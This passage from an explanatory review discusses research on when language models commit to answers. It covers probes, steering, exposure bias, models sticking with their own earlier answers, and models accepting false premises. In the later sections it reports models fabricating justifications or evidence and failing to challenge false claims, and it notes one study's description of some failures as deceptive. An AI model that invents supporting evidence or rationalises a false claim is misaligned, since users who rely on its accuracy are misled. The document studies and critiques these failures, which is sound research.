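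They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model saw 64 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and had to continue with 64 more. They used seven curves, with averages from −50 to 50, and ran each 100 times. For a curve with an average of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. Later numbers moved towards the true average, sometimes after overshooting it.

The researchers then showed each model only the 64 numbers it had produced itself and asked it to continue. With the same curve, Llama's first number now averaged 9.4. But the gain wasn't general. Starting from its own numbers made a significant difference for Llama on five of the seven curves, and on two of those it moved the first number further from the true average. It made no significant difference for Qwen on any of the curves.

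In another test, the models listed 60 guesses at people's heights. Yan and colleagues tried to predict upcoming numbers from the models' internal activity eight tokens earlier. The predictions became much more accurate later in the lists, which the researchers interpret as the model settling on a plan. But the test used greedy decoding, which can make a model repeat itself, and repetition would also make later numbers easier to predict.

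A poor start doesn't always persist. But recovery is easier in number lists than in answers, because the model doesn't have to justify its first number and the 64 real samples stay in the input as evidence against a biased start. Ortega and colleagues would expect little self-delusion when such evidence stays in the input. Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for ordinary text.

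### Training on correct text

During training, a model usually predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch, known as exposure bias, can make errors cascade, because one mistake puts the model in a situation that training didn't prepare it for, and it then makes another.

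*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that critics of language models mix up two failures, one in generating text and one in training.

The failure in generation is simple accumulation. If a model has a probability $\epsilon$ of getting each token wrong, a response of $T$ tokens is entirely correct with a probability of about

$$(1 - \epsilon)^T$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, about 87% of 200-token responses contain at least one wrong token. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this snowballing, but it is weaker than the effect that Zhang and colleagues measured, because the calculation gives only the probability of making any error and doesn't imply that errors become more frequent after the first. A model with this problem may still have learned the task well, and a program that checks the model's output and backtracks could correct the errors.

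The failure in training is worse, because the model never learns to choose the right first token. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate this with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists every link in the network, the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the correct path.

Only the first move is hard, because it requires looking ahead to see which path reaches the goal. After that, each point has just one link onward, which the model can look up in the list. Teacher forcing always gives the model the correct first move when it predicts the rest. The model can get nearly every token right by looking up links, so training does little to teach it the first move. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

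The puzzle is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal, but the models failed even on new puzzles of exactly the kind they had trained on. A follow-up, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), reports that two versions of GPT-2 and Mamba, a different type of network, did no better than picking a path at random, even when there were only two paths. Training the models to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings.

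An answer that gives its verdict first has a similar structure. After the model writes "No", the familiar phrases of a justification are easy to predict, but the verdict may depend on reasoning that appears later or not at all. A model could learn to justify verdicts fluently without learning to reach them well. This is an analogy that the puzzle experiments don't test.

Exposure bias and self-delusion are easy to confuse because both begin when a model treats its own output as if someone else had written it. Exposure bias shrinks as the model gets better at predicting what an expert would write. But Ortega and colleagues argue that self-delusion remains regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data, because the expert's text depends on facts the model was never shown. Training on the model's own mistakes could help with either problem, provided someone who knows the facts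 supplies the right continuation.

### Does it matter who wrote the words?

The same tokens have the same effect whoever produced them, but the input can also include information about who wrote each part, which might matter a great deal.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked it for a final answer, either showing its original choice or replacing it with "xx". Usually they also gave it advice from a fictitious second model and stated how accurate that model was.

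Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its original choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. When the advice disagreed with its original choice, Gemma changed 85% of its hidden answers but only 39% of its visible ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see their original choices.

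The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence as the probability it gave to its original choice. With the choice hidden and no advice, its final confidence was almost exactly what Bayes' rule would give, but with the choice visible, it was too high by 0.21 on average. Seeing its own answer made the model more confident in it, even though the answer added no new information, as in the invented example where a belief of 0.3 became 0.79.

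In a much easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed that wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. This fits the prediction that a model's own words influence it most when it is unsure.

The researchers next told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is driven to be consistent with itself and isn't just anchored to whatever answer it sees.

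A careful reasoner would do the opposite, because another model's answer might contain new information, while the model's own answer usually doesn't. This also counts against the simplest version of the self-delusion account, in which a model treats all text alike. The coherence explanation fits better, because people in conversation tend to defend what they have said themselves and feel free to disagree with others.

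But the comparison is flawed because the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", while the original prompt didn't describe Gemma's own answer that way. Gemma may have discounted the answer because of that description. It would be fairer to describe the accuracy of both models in the same way. These experiments also took place over two turns, and the user openly invited the model to reconsider, which doesn't happen when a model is in the middle of a response.

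(A related study, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, adapted tasks from human psychology for 19 models and found that they may judge options in ways that support their earlier choices.)

Garcia's experiments varied who actually wrote the text. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer 69% of the time when it worked from its own solutions with a wrong last line added, and 63% of the time when the solutions came from another source, a difference within chance. Garcia's result doesn't conflict with the Gemma result, because Kumaran and colleagues changed what the model was *told* about the author.

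### A wrong last line

Garcia's most direct test used 60 artificial problems with solutions that gave the correct steps but not the answer. Adding a wrong final sentence led the model to give that wrong answer in 61.7% of trials. But without that sentence, the model reached the right answer only 16.7% of the time, so there was rarely a correct conclusion to override.

A test with 200 school math problems is more convincing. Given the steps without a final answer, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% of the problems. When Garcia added a strongly worded wrong conclusion, the model repeated it on 87% of the problems. These results imply that on at least 45% of the problems, the model could work out the answer but still gave the wrong one. However, it may have treated "The answer is 24" as an instruction about what to output, as Garcia acknowledges.

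The effect is weaker in larger models, although not evenly. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of wrong last lines that the model repeated fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. But Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, which also have about 14 billion parameters, repeated 30% and 48%, respectively. Garcia didn't test any frontier models.

The wrong answer's position mattered about as much as the model's size. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a line marked "Context:" above the question, the 7-billion-parameter model repeated it only 2% of the time. One reason may be that the line wasn't presented as the model's own verdict. Another may be the correct steps that came between the wrong answer and the model's response. By contrast, a model that opens with a wrong verdict usually goes on to write steps that support it, and those steps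 may do more than the opening word to keep it committed to that verdict.

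## Is the answer settled by the first words, or before them?

A model processes the whole question before it writes its first word, and it may settle on an answer while doing so. In that case, the opening word only reflects that answer, and the rest of the response would support the same answer whichever word came first. The invented model in the "opening as symptom" row behaves this way, and GPT-4 may have done the same when it answered that 9791 is not prime.

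This objection combines several claims that need separate tests. A signal inside the network may predict the answer before the first word is written, but the network might not use that signal. Even if it does, later words might still change the answer.

### Reading an answer from inside the network

At each layer, a transformer represents every token of its input as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from hidden states. To build one, researchers collect hidden states from many responses, label each with the answer the model eventually gave, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

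Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models reasoned in writing and then answered yes/no questions about logical deduction, acceptable behavior, the plausibility of statements about sports, and whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.

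The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Cox and colleagues averaged these states over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely a new hidden state points in the direction of $w$, the more the probe favors "yes". The researchers scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

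The probe's AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and acceptable behavior. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the two tasks where written reasoning improved accuracy most on average. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly. This suggests that the probe was detecting the answer the model would give, not just the correct one.

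A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Cox and colleagues added multiples of $w$ to the hidden states while the model was responding, a technique called steering. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding a random vector of the same length. In one case, the steered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

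In that example, the model wrote the false claim before it stated any verdict, so snowballing from a written verdict can't have caused it. A leaning inside the network can apparently produce a false justification by itself.

The steering was crude, though. Cox and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind the reversed answers. In a sample of 200 responses, 108 made false claims and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, only 47 used false claims to argue validly for the wrong answer, and 40 made true claims but drew the wrong conclusion. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through an earlier decision.

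Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, used probes on hidden states to predict whether instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models would get multiple-choice questions wrong. Before the first token, the AUC ranged from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.84 for the largest. Probing one token later raised it by only 0.005 on average. On these questions, nearly everything the probe could detect about a coming error was present before the model had written anything.

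### How much probability did the right answer have?

The probabilities for the first token are more direct evidence, because they are the network's own output and need no trained classifier. An answer can have several names, which may start with different tokens, so Yeom and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens that can begin the correct answer.

Write $S_c$ for the set of first tokens of every accepted spelling of an answer $c$. At step $t$, the summed probability is

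$$P_{\text{mass}}(t; c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Instruction-tuned models usually start answering short factual questions immediately, so the step that matters is $t = 1$, before the response has any words.

In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigns a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", which can begin "Cathedral". With small amounts on other spellings, the tokens that could begin the correct answer have a total probability, $P_{\text{mass}}$, of 0.501. But the most probable single token is "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312, so greedy decoding gives a wrong answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would start with a token that could begin the correct answer about half the time.

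Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if $P_{\text{mass}}$ was at least 0.2 when the model began its answer. They gave 3,000 short questions to each of nine instruction-tuned models and used greedy decoding throughout. Commitment failures made up between 16% and 47% of the wrong answers, with higher shares in larger models. Six of the nine models show the pattern:

| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token wrong | First token acceptable |
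|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

The larger models made fewer mistakes overall but more mistakes of this kind. (The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others, so size isn't the only difference in that family.)

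The abstract attributes the trend to instruction tuning, which it describes as sharpening a model's commitment to an answer. The evidence comes from cases where the first token was wrong. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest, and in Llama it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. In most base models it stayed near 0.30 regardless of size.

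Instruction tuning therefore seems to make large models more confident in these mistakes, but it doesn't clearly make the mistakes more common. Commitment failures made up 42% of errors in the 72-billion-parameter base model and 41% in its instruction-tuned version. For the 70-billion Llama, the figures were 40% and 47%. The share also rose with size among the Llama base models, from 18% to 40%.

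### Did the model know the answer?

$P_{\text{mass}}$ is a weak test of knowledge, and so weak support for the claim in the paper's subtitle that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer". In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model began with an acceptable token and went wrong afterward. Suppose the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Lambert". All the probability on "Adam" counts towards $P_{\text{mass}}$, even if the model had no chance of continuing with "Smith". The same happens when an accepted name starts with "Saint" or "The".

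Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish between these possibilities. Some of the 80% may not be errors, because the grading only checks whether a response matches a listed spelling. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, about four in five of these responses also had a second token that fit the correct answer.

The cases with a wrong first token are clearer evidence, but they account for 3% of all errors in the smallest Qwen model and 10% in the largest Llama, much less than the headline range. Even in these cases, the model might have given another wrong answer if it had started with a token in $S_c$.

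The Saint Basil's example is also unusual for a large instruction-tuned model. Yeom and colleagues compared wrong-first-token cases with correct answers from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, all with $P_{\text{mass}}$ of at least 0.2. The most probable acceptable token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. In the main text, they attribute this gap to the failures spreading the same total over more spellings. But an appendix shows that the totals differed just as much, at about 0.26 and 0.79. In the typical failure, one spelling had about 98% of the right answer's probability, and a wrong answer was more probable.

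Adding up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings before picking one would therefore fix very little. When the researchers tried a version of this, it corrected about 2% of the cases where the first token was wrong in the two largest instruction-tuned models, and about 6% in their base versions.

These cases still bear on the objection because the wrong answer came first, so no earlier words of the response could have pushed the model towards it. The first word reflected a preference that the network already had. But a preference of about 0.5 is far from a settled decision. Another sample from the same network could easily have begun with a different answer, and the words after it would then have had that answer to match.

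(The paper is inconsistent about answers in full sentences. Its main text reports an average $P_{\text{mass}}$ of 0.77 at the point where wrong answers appear, while an appendix on the same kind of test says that it stayed near zero throughout.)

### Following the preference through a response

When a model reasons before giving its verdict, its preference can change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tracked this preference token by token in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. (This is a different group from the one that wrote the 2023 snowballing paper.) The main task was to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in five lines, the last of which was "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

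At each position before the verdict, the researchers calculated how probable the model found each of the two verdicts as a continuation. The preference is the difference of the logarithms:

$$\delta_t = \log p(\text{yes} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) - \log p(\text{no} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

A value of 2 means that, between the two, "yes" has about 88% of the probability. The researchers dated commitment to the earliest position where $\delta_t$ favored the eventual answer by at least 2 and never changed sides afterward. This measures the model's output probabilities, and it can only be calculated once the answer is complete, because until then the preference could still change.

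(Letting the model continue greedily from each position would have been useless, because it would only have reproduced the rest of the same response.)

On average, the preference settled 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict in three versions of the parity task, and 31 tokens before it in a task of judging which of two sums is larger. The model got 84% of those comparisons right. In eight of the comparisons it got wrong, its preference had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before the verdict, so the measure tracks what the model is about to say, whether or not it's true.

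These leads are less surprising than they look, because the text more or less states the answer before the verdict. The model writes the total on one line and "parity = even" or "parity = odd" on the next, just before the verdict. The verdict is easy to work out from the total, and the parity line settles it. The median lead in the basic version was 10 tokens, which is probably about the distance from the total to the verdict.

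The preference also reversed about four times per response before settling. In this task, then, the model probably worked out its answer as it wrote, since it didn't start with a fixed one and fill in the form to match.

In the same experiment, a probe trained to predict $\delta_t$ from hidden states reached a correlation of about 0.95 on new questions in the same format. Probes trained on the other formats reached only about 0.4 when the instructions and line labels changed. So a direction that encodes the answer under one prompt may not encode it under another. Steering was also inconclusive. It moved $\delta_t$ by at most 0.12 on average, when the typical distance to the tipping point was 2.6, and it changed none of the final answers.

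### Could the model have answered sooner?

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, looked for early answers without access to the model's internals. They cut off complete reasoning from Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B at 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and tested each fragment in two ways. In one test, they added a phrase that forced the model to give its final answer immediately. In the other, they let the model continue freely eight times and counted how many attempts ended in the correct answer.

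Wang and Zhu call an answer recoverable once at least six of the eight attempts succeed (seven for models with thinking switched off). By this standard, 52% to 88% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer became recoverable, depending on the model and the type of problem. They conclude that models write most of their reasoning after they have determined their answer.

That doesn't follow, because the continuations did more reasoning of their own. With Qwen3-32B on competition math, the attempts that started from the first 10% were slightly longer than the reasoning that had been cut off. They were also hardly more successful than starting over. Of the problems the model could solve at all, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts solved 87.6%, and continuing from the 10% mark solved 89.0%. An answer can be recoverable in this sense simply because the model is good at the problem. The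 early reasoning seems to have contributed more on graduate-level science questions, where fresh attempts did 14 to 20 points worse than the method based on fragments.

Forced answers are a stricter test, and they indicate that the answer is settled later. At the 10% mark, Qwen3-32B got only 34% of its forced answers right, although about 70% of the problems were recoverable. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, it gave 50 when forced but the correct −50 in all eight free continuations. For another problem, whose answer is 256, its forced answer was 4, a value from an intermediate step.

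Wang and Zhu describe this gap as models knowing the answer before they can say it. A simpler reading is that the model could work out the answer but hadn't done so yet. The intermediate values fit that reading well, and so does the theoretical limit on what a few forward passes can compute. Forcing can also mislead in the other direction, since an abrupt demand for an answer may disrupt a model that was reasoning correctly. When the researchers tried five phrases on this model, forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41%.

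The two tests agreed once the model had written half its reasoning. In a closer look at 50 problems, 91% of forced answers were right at that point. So a good deal of reasoning comes after the answer is available, although much less than the recoverability figures imply.

### Failures that start early and failures that don't

These methods can be applied to single responses. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, instead looked for early commitment across whole sets of problems. They measured how uncertain a model was about each token it wrote, and used these measurements to train a classifier to predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong. They compared predictions based on only the opening of a response, from the first 128 tokens up to the first 2,048, with predictions based on the full response.

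If the beginning of a response predicts errors better than the whole response, they call the pattern committed failure, meaning that the model settled on a wrong path early and the rest of the response adds only noise. If the whole response predicts errors best, they call it persistent uncertainty. They found committed failure in 14 of 23 combinations of model and problem set, and persistent uncertainty in the other nine. The same model could show both patterns. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, showed committed failure on competition math and persistent uncertainty on grade-school math.

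The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is thin. In the committed group, the early tokens improved the classifier's score by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper stresses that the difference was positive in all 14 combinations, but the researchers put them in that group because the difference was positive. They also picked the best of several starting lengths for each combination, which would make a small advantage likely even by chance. Only a few combinations, such as Gemma4-31B on coding problems, showed a clear difference on their own.

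The uncertainty of the tokens also doesn't directly show whether an answer already exists inside the network. But in the nine other combinations, later parts of the response still carried information about whether the model would fail, which suggests that early lock-in shouldn't be the default explanation for a wrong answer.

### Formed early, but open to change

Two more experiments by Cox and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether later words can override an early answer. They took 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one experiment, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it, then had the model finish the response.

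| Task | AUC of the probe before reasoning | Answers changed after removing the reasoning | Answers changed after wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

(The ranges cover the five models.)

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had its answer before it started reasoning. But it shows only that the model didn't need the reasoning. Two of the Qwen models kept all their answers on logical deduction, even though the probes for that task were the weakest. These models may have worked out the answer only when asked for it.

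The evidence that the model has an answer early is much stronger for anachronisms, because the probe could predict the answer and the model rarely needed its reasoning to reach it. Yet wrong reasoning overturned more than half of these answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model has an answer but changes it when text contradicts it.

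Changing only the words of the response, while keeping the question the same, often changed the answer. This rules out the strongest form of the objection, because the words must have had an effect of their own, even where the network clearly favored one answer before it wrote anything.

How easily an answer can be overturned doesn't seem to depend on how early it forms. The probes were about equally accurate on questions about anachronisms and acceptable behavior, but wrong reasoning changed far fewer answers about behavior. A near-perfect probe shows that an answer is readable early, but gives little indication of how firmly the model will hold it.

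Models can also abandon a correct answer they have already written, without outside interference. Wang and Zhu examined 29 math problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong with full reasoning but right when they stopped it early. In all 29, the model had written the correct answer before replacing it with a wrong one.

Reasoning models may form their answers later. When Cox and colleagues repeated their probing on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probes were considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms. Steering changed the model's answers no more than random directions did, even on anachronisms. The researchers suspect that such a model relies more on its written reasoning and less on its initial leaning. If so, its opening words could matter more, because less of the answer is decided before the model writes them.

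A whole passage of wrong reasoning influences an answer much more strongly than a single opening word, so these results don't show how much a mistaken "No" or "She won it for" can do. To find out, researchers would need to measure which answer the model favors before the first word, then swap that word and see whether the final answer matches the earlier preference or the new word. None of these five studies did that, and none used questions with false premises, where the network may detect the false premise and still answer as if it were true.

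## Why do models go along with false premises in a question?

People accept unstated assumptions all the time. If a colleague says, "My sister is picking me up at six," nobody asks for proof that the sister exists. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). When a remark requires a presupposition that the conversation doesn't yet contain, that presupposition becomes part of the conversation. This is why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd, because the second half adds nothing to what the first half presupposed.

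Lewis compared this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls. If a batter walks after three, the count stays at three and the batter has broken the rules. In conversation, however, the score tends to change so that whatever people say counts as correct play.

The rule holds only if nobody objects, and it may not extend to people who already believe otherwise. *Lewis*, a handout for a philosophy of language course at MIT, questions whether a presupposition, which can fill a gap in what people believe, could also make them give up a prior belief. For example, someone who knows that the colleague is an only child would probably say so.

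Objecting to a false premise can also be socially awkward. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, imagine that Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is. If Mary replies that France has no king, she corrects Peter and may embarrass him. If she says "65", she lets him think that she also believes France has a king. People often avoid contradicting one another, and they do this even with robots.

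A model trained on human text could learn both habits. If it accommodated only as a well-informed listener does, it would accept false premises mainly on subjects it knows little about. Lachenmaier and colleagues designed their study to separate gaps in knowledge from failures to object. They asked GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B directly whether German parties held certain positions, then asked loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the truth. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD did not favor permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD does favor them, but Llama replied that many voters were angry that it didn't.

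The study reports that the models had significant trouble rejecting such beliefs. In the companion study, Sieker and colleagues tested the same three models on false political presuppositions and varied the wording used to convey them.

### Stronger assumptions, more agreement

Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning models left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged, averaged across very different kinds of request. The researchers collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five requests. The examples below are invented and use the false claim that goldfish have a three-second memory.

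| Level | Kind of request | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral question | Do goldfish have a three-second memory? |
| 1 | Tentative belief | I think goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Is that right? |
| 2 | Clear presupposition | Which studies showed that goldfish have a three-second memory? |
| 3 | Request for an article | Write an article about why goldfish have a three-second memory. |
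| 4 | Demand for evidence | Write a report proving that goldfish have a three-second memory. Cite the research. |

Level 0 presupposes nothing, so including it makes the average look better. At level 4, models failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims even with reasoning switched on.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, and four of the six models gained less than 3. The results look different when true and false claims are separated. (For GPT-OSS and GPT-5 Mini, "with" means a medium level of reasoning, and GPT-5 Mini's "without" means its minimal level.)

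| Model | False claims rejected, without → with reasoning | True claims supported, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 64.2% → 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 76.8% → 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 80.0% → 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 70.4% → 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

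Some of the improvement on false claims may not come from better judgment. Qwen 3 8B rejected more false claims when it reasoned, but it also supported fewer true ones, so it may just have become more likely to disagree. Reasoning also made models less likely to give a neutral response, which always counts as wrong when a claim is either true or false. On claims with mixed evidence, where neutral is the right response, GPT-OSS's score fell from 25.7% to 7.9%.

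To find out how reasoning leads to a wrong answer, the researchers read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. The model expressed uncertainty while reasoning in 57% of them. In 82% of those cases (about 47% of all 240), it made small errors while assembling evidence for the claim and carried them into later steps, which led to a coherent, confident and wrong conclusion.

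This looks like snowballing, but the study didn't test whether the early errors caused the later ones. All 240 responses were failures, so there is no way to tell whether successful responses contain just as many small errors. Nobody corrected an early error to see whether the conclusion would change. The errors could also occur because the model was already inclined to support a false claim, for which accurate evidence is hard to find.

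Sathyanathan and colleagues also describe 43% of the failures as showing deceptive behavior, such as leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. But half of the 240 responses came from levels 3 and 4, where the user had asked for text supporting the claim. A one-sided article leaves out contrary evidence by design, so in some of these cases the model may have been following instructions. That doesn't excuse the roughly 12% of failures in which the model made up evidence, nearly all at those two levels.

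### Some false premises get through much more easily

Other studies report very different rates at which models accept false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. That rate was 42 to 62 percentage points higher than the rates for comparable small models.

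By contrast, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with prompts of different formats and lengths and found almost no agreement with false premises. The highest rate in any condition was 8.3% (five of 60 responses), and the whole dataset contained only 19 responses in which the model accepted a false premise.

Whether a model corrects a false detail may also depend on the detail's role in the question. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about images, models corrected about 56% of false identities but only 15% of false locations. They often answered the user's main question without correcting the location. A person might do the same if asked what "the man on the left" is holding when the only man is on the right. According to the paper, the particular words swapped into the questions may explain part of the difference.

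### The same false claim inside a routine task

Whether a model corrects a false premise can depend on the rest of the request. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008. The model replied that the car had reached customers in 2012. When the researchers added that the user was writing a literature review and wanted formal academic prose in LaTeX, covering only what the request outlined, the model accepted the false date and described the car's "public debut" in 2008.

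They tested eight models on 300 false premises in early 2026, with each premise on its own and inside task requests. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Corrected on its own | Corrected inside tasks, by the published score | Fully accepted in a single-score test of the complete task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 60.0% |
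| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 4.0% |

The second column of results makes the models look worse than they would on a typical request. The researchers wrapped each premise in up to ten different task requests, and a single full acceptance was enough to count as a failure. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 premises on their own and fully accepted 259 of these at least once, which gives

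$$\frac{289 - 259}{300} = 10.0\%$$

Even a low rate of acceptance produces many failures on this measure. If a model accepted a premise 4% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts would be

$$1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%$$

This is close to the 31% that Chen and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column of the table is a better guide to ordinary use. For GPT-5.1, full acceptance rose from 0.7% with the bare premise to 30.0% with the complete task prompt, which is still a large effect. (In the scoring, full acceptance means treating the claim as fact with no sign of doubt, so hedged acceptance doesn't count.)

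The task prompts also discourage the comments that the study looks for. They include phrases such as "no disclaimers needed" and "without any extra explanations or content", so a model that leaves out a correction is partly following instructions. A wrong date in a literature review would still serve the user badly, but the study measures how models resolve a conflict between accuracy and instructions, as well as whether they recognize errors.

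Chen and colleagues added each element of the task prompt separately to see which mattered. Telling the model who the user was and why they wanted the text raised full acceptance by an average of only 0.4 points across six models. A mild instruction to stick to the task raised it by 10.1 points, and a length limit by 8.9. All the elements together raised it by 32.6 points.

A lack of space can't fully explain why length limits affect how often models accept false premises. With the mild instruction, Gemini fully accepted 14.7% of false premises when there was no limit and 39.5% when the limit was 3,000 words, which leaves plenty of room for a correction. GPT-5.1 was closer to the expected pattern of more acceptance under tighter limits, with 18.3% at 50 words and 11.7% at 3,000.

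Acceptance rose much further with more explicit instructions. GPT-5.1 fully accepted 90% of premises when instructed to state the claim as fact without caveats. Acceptance fell to 38% when the prompt also included an instruction to ignore safety guidelines. Chen and colleagues suggest that this wording triggered the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

The results also fit the idea that presuppositions fill gaps in a model's knowledge more easily than they override what it has learned. Qwen3.5-9B fully accepted 68% of premises about product versions that didn't exist, but only 28% of false attributions, such as the claim that Einstein won his Nobel Prize for relativity. A model can't easily tell an invented version from one released after its training ended, so it may answer only that the claim can't be verified. The scoring counts that answer as a correction, so a correction doesn't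 always show that the model has learned the correct fact.

Gaps in knowledge can't explain why adding a task makes such a difference, though. The model has the same stored knowledge in both conditions.

### Does the network register the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects a false claim whether it appears alone or inside a task, and that the task changes only what the model does next. To support this, they took 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they appeared alone but accepted inside a task, and compared the two cases at each of the model's 32 layers.

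They first looked at the tokens of the false claim. The hidden states there were nearly identical with and without the task, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. In both conditions, the network's predictions were also about equally uncertain, and it gave the claim's tokens about the same probability.

The result was different for the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which produces the first word of the response. The two conditions overlapped in layers 3 to 7, separated into distinct groups in layers 11 to 23, and moved slightly closer together again near the final layer.

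Finally, Chen and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. They compared how much attention the last token gave the false claim with and without a task around it. With the task, the claim got about 0.6 times as much attention in the early layers and 2 to 2.3 times as much in the later layers. They conclude that the task draws attention away from the error while the response is turning towards compliance, and that attention returns too late to change the outcome.

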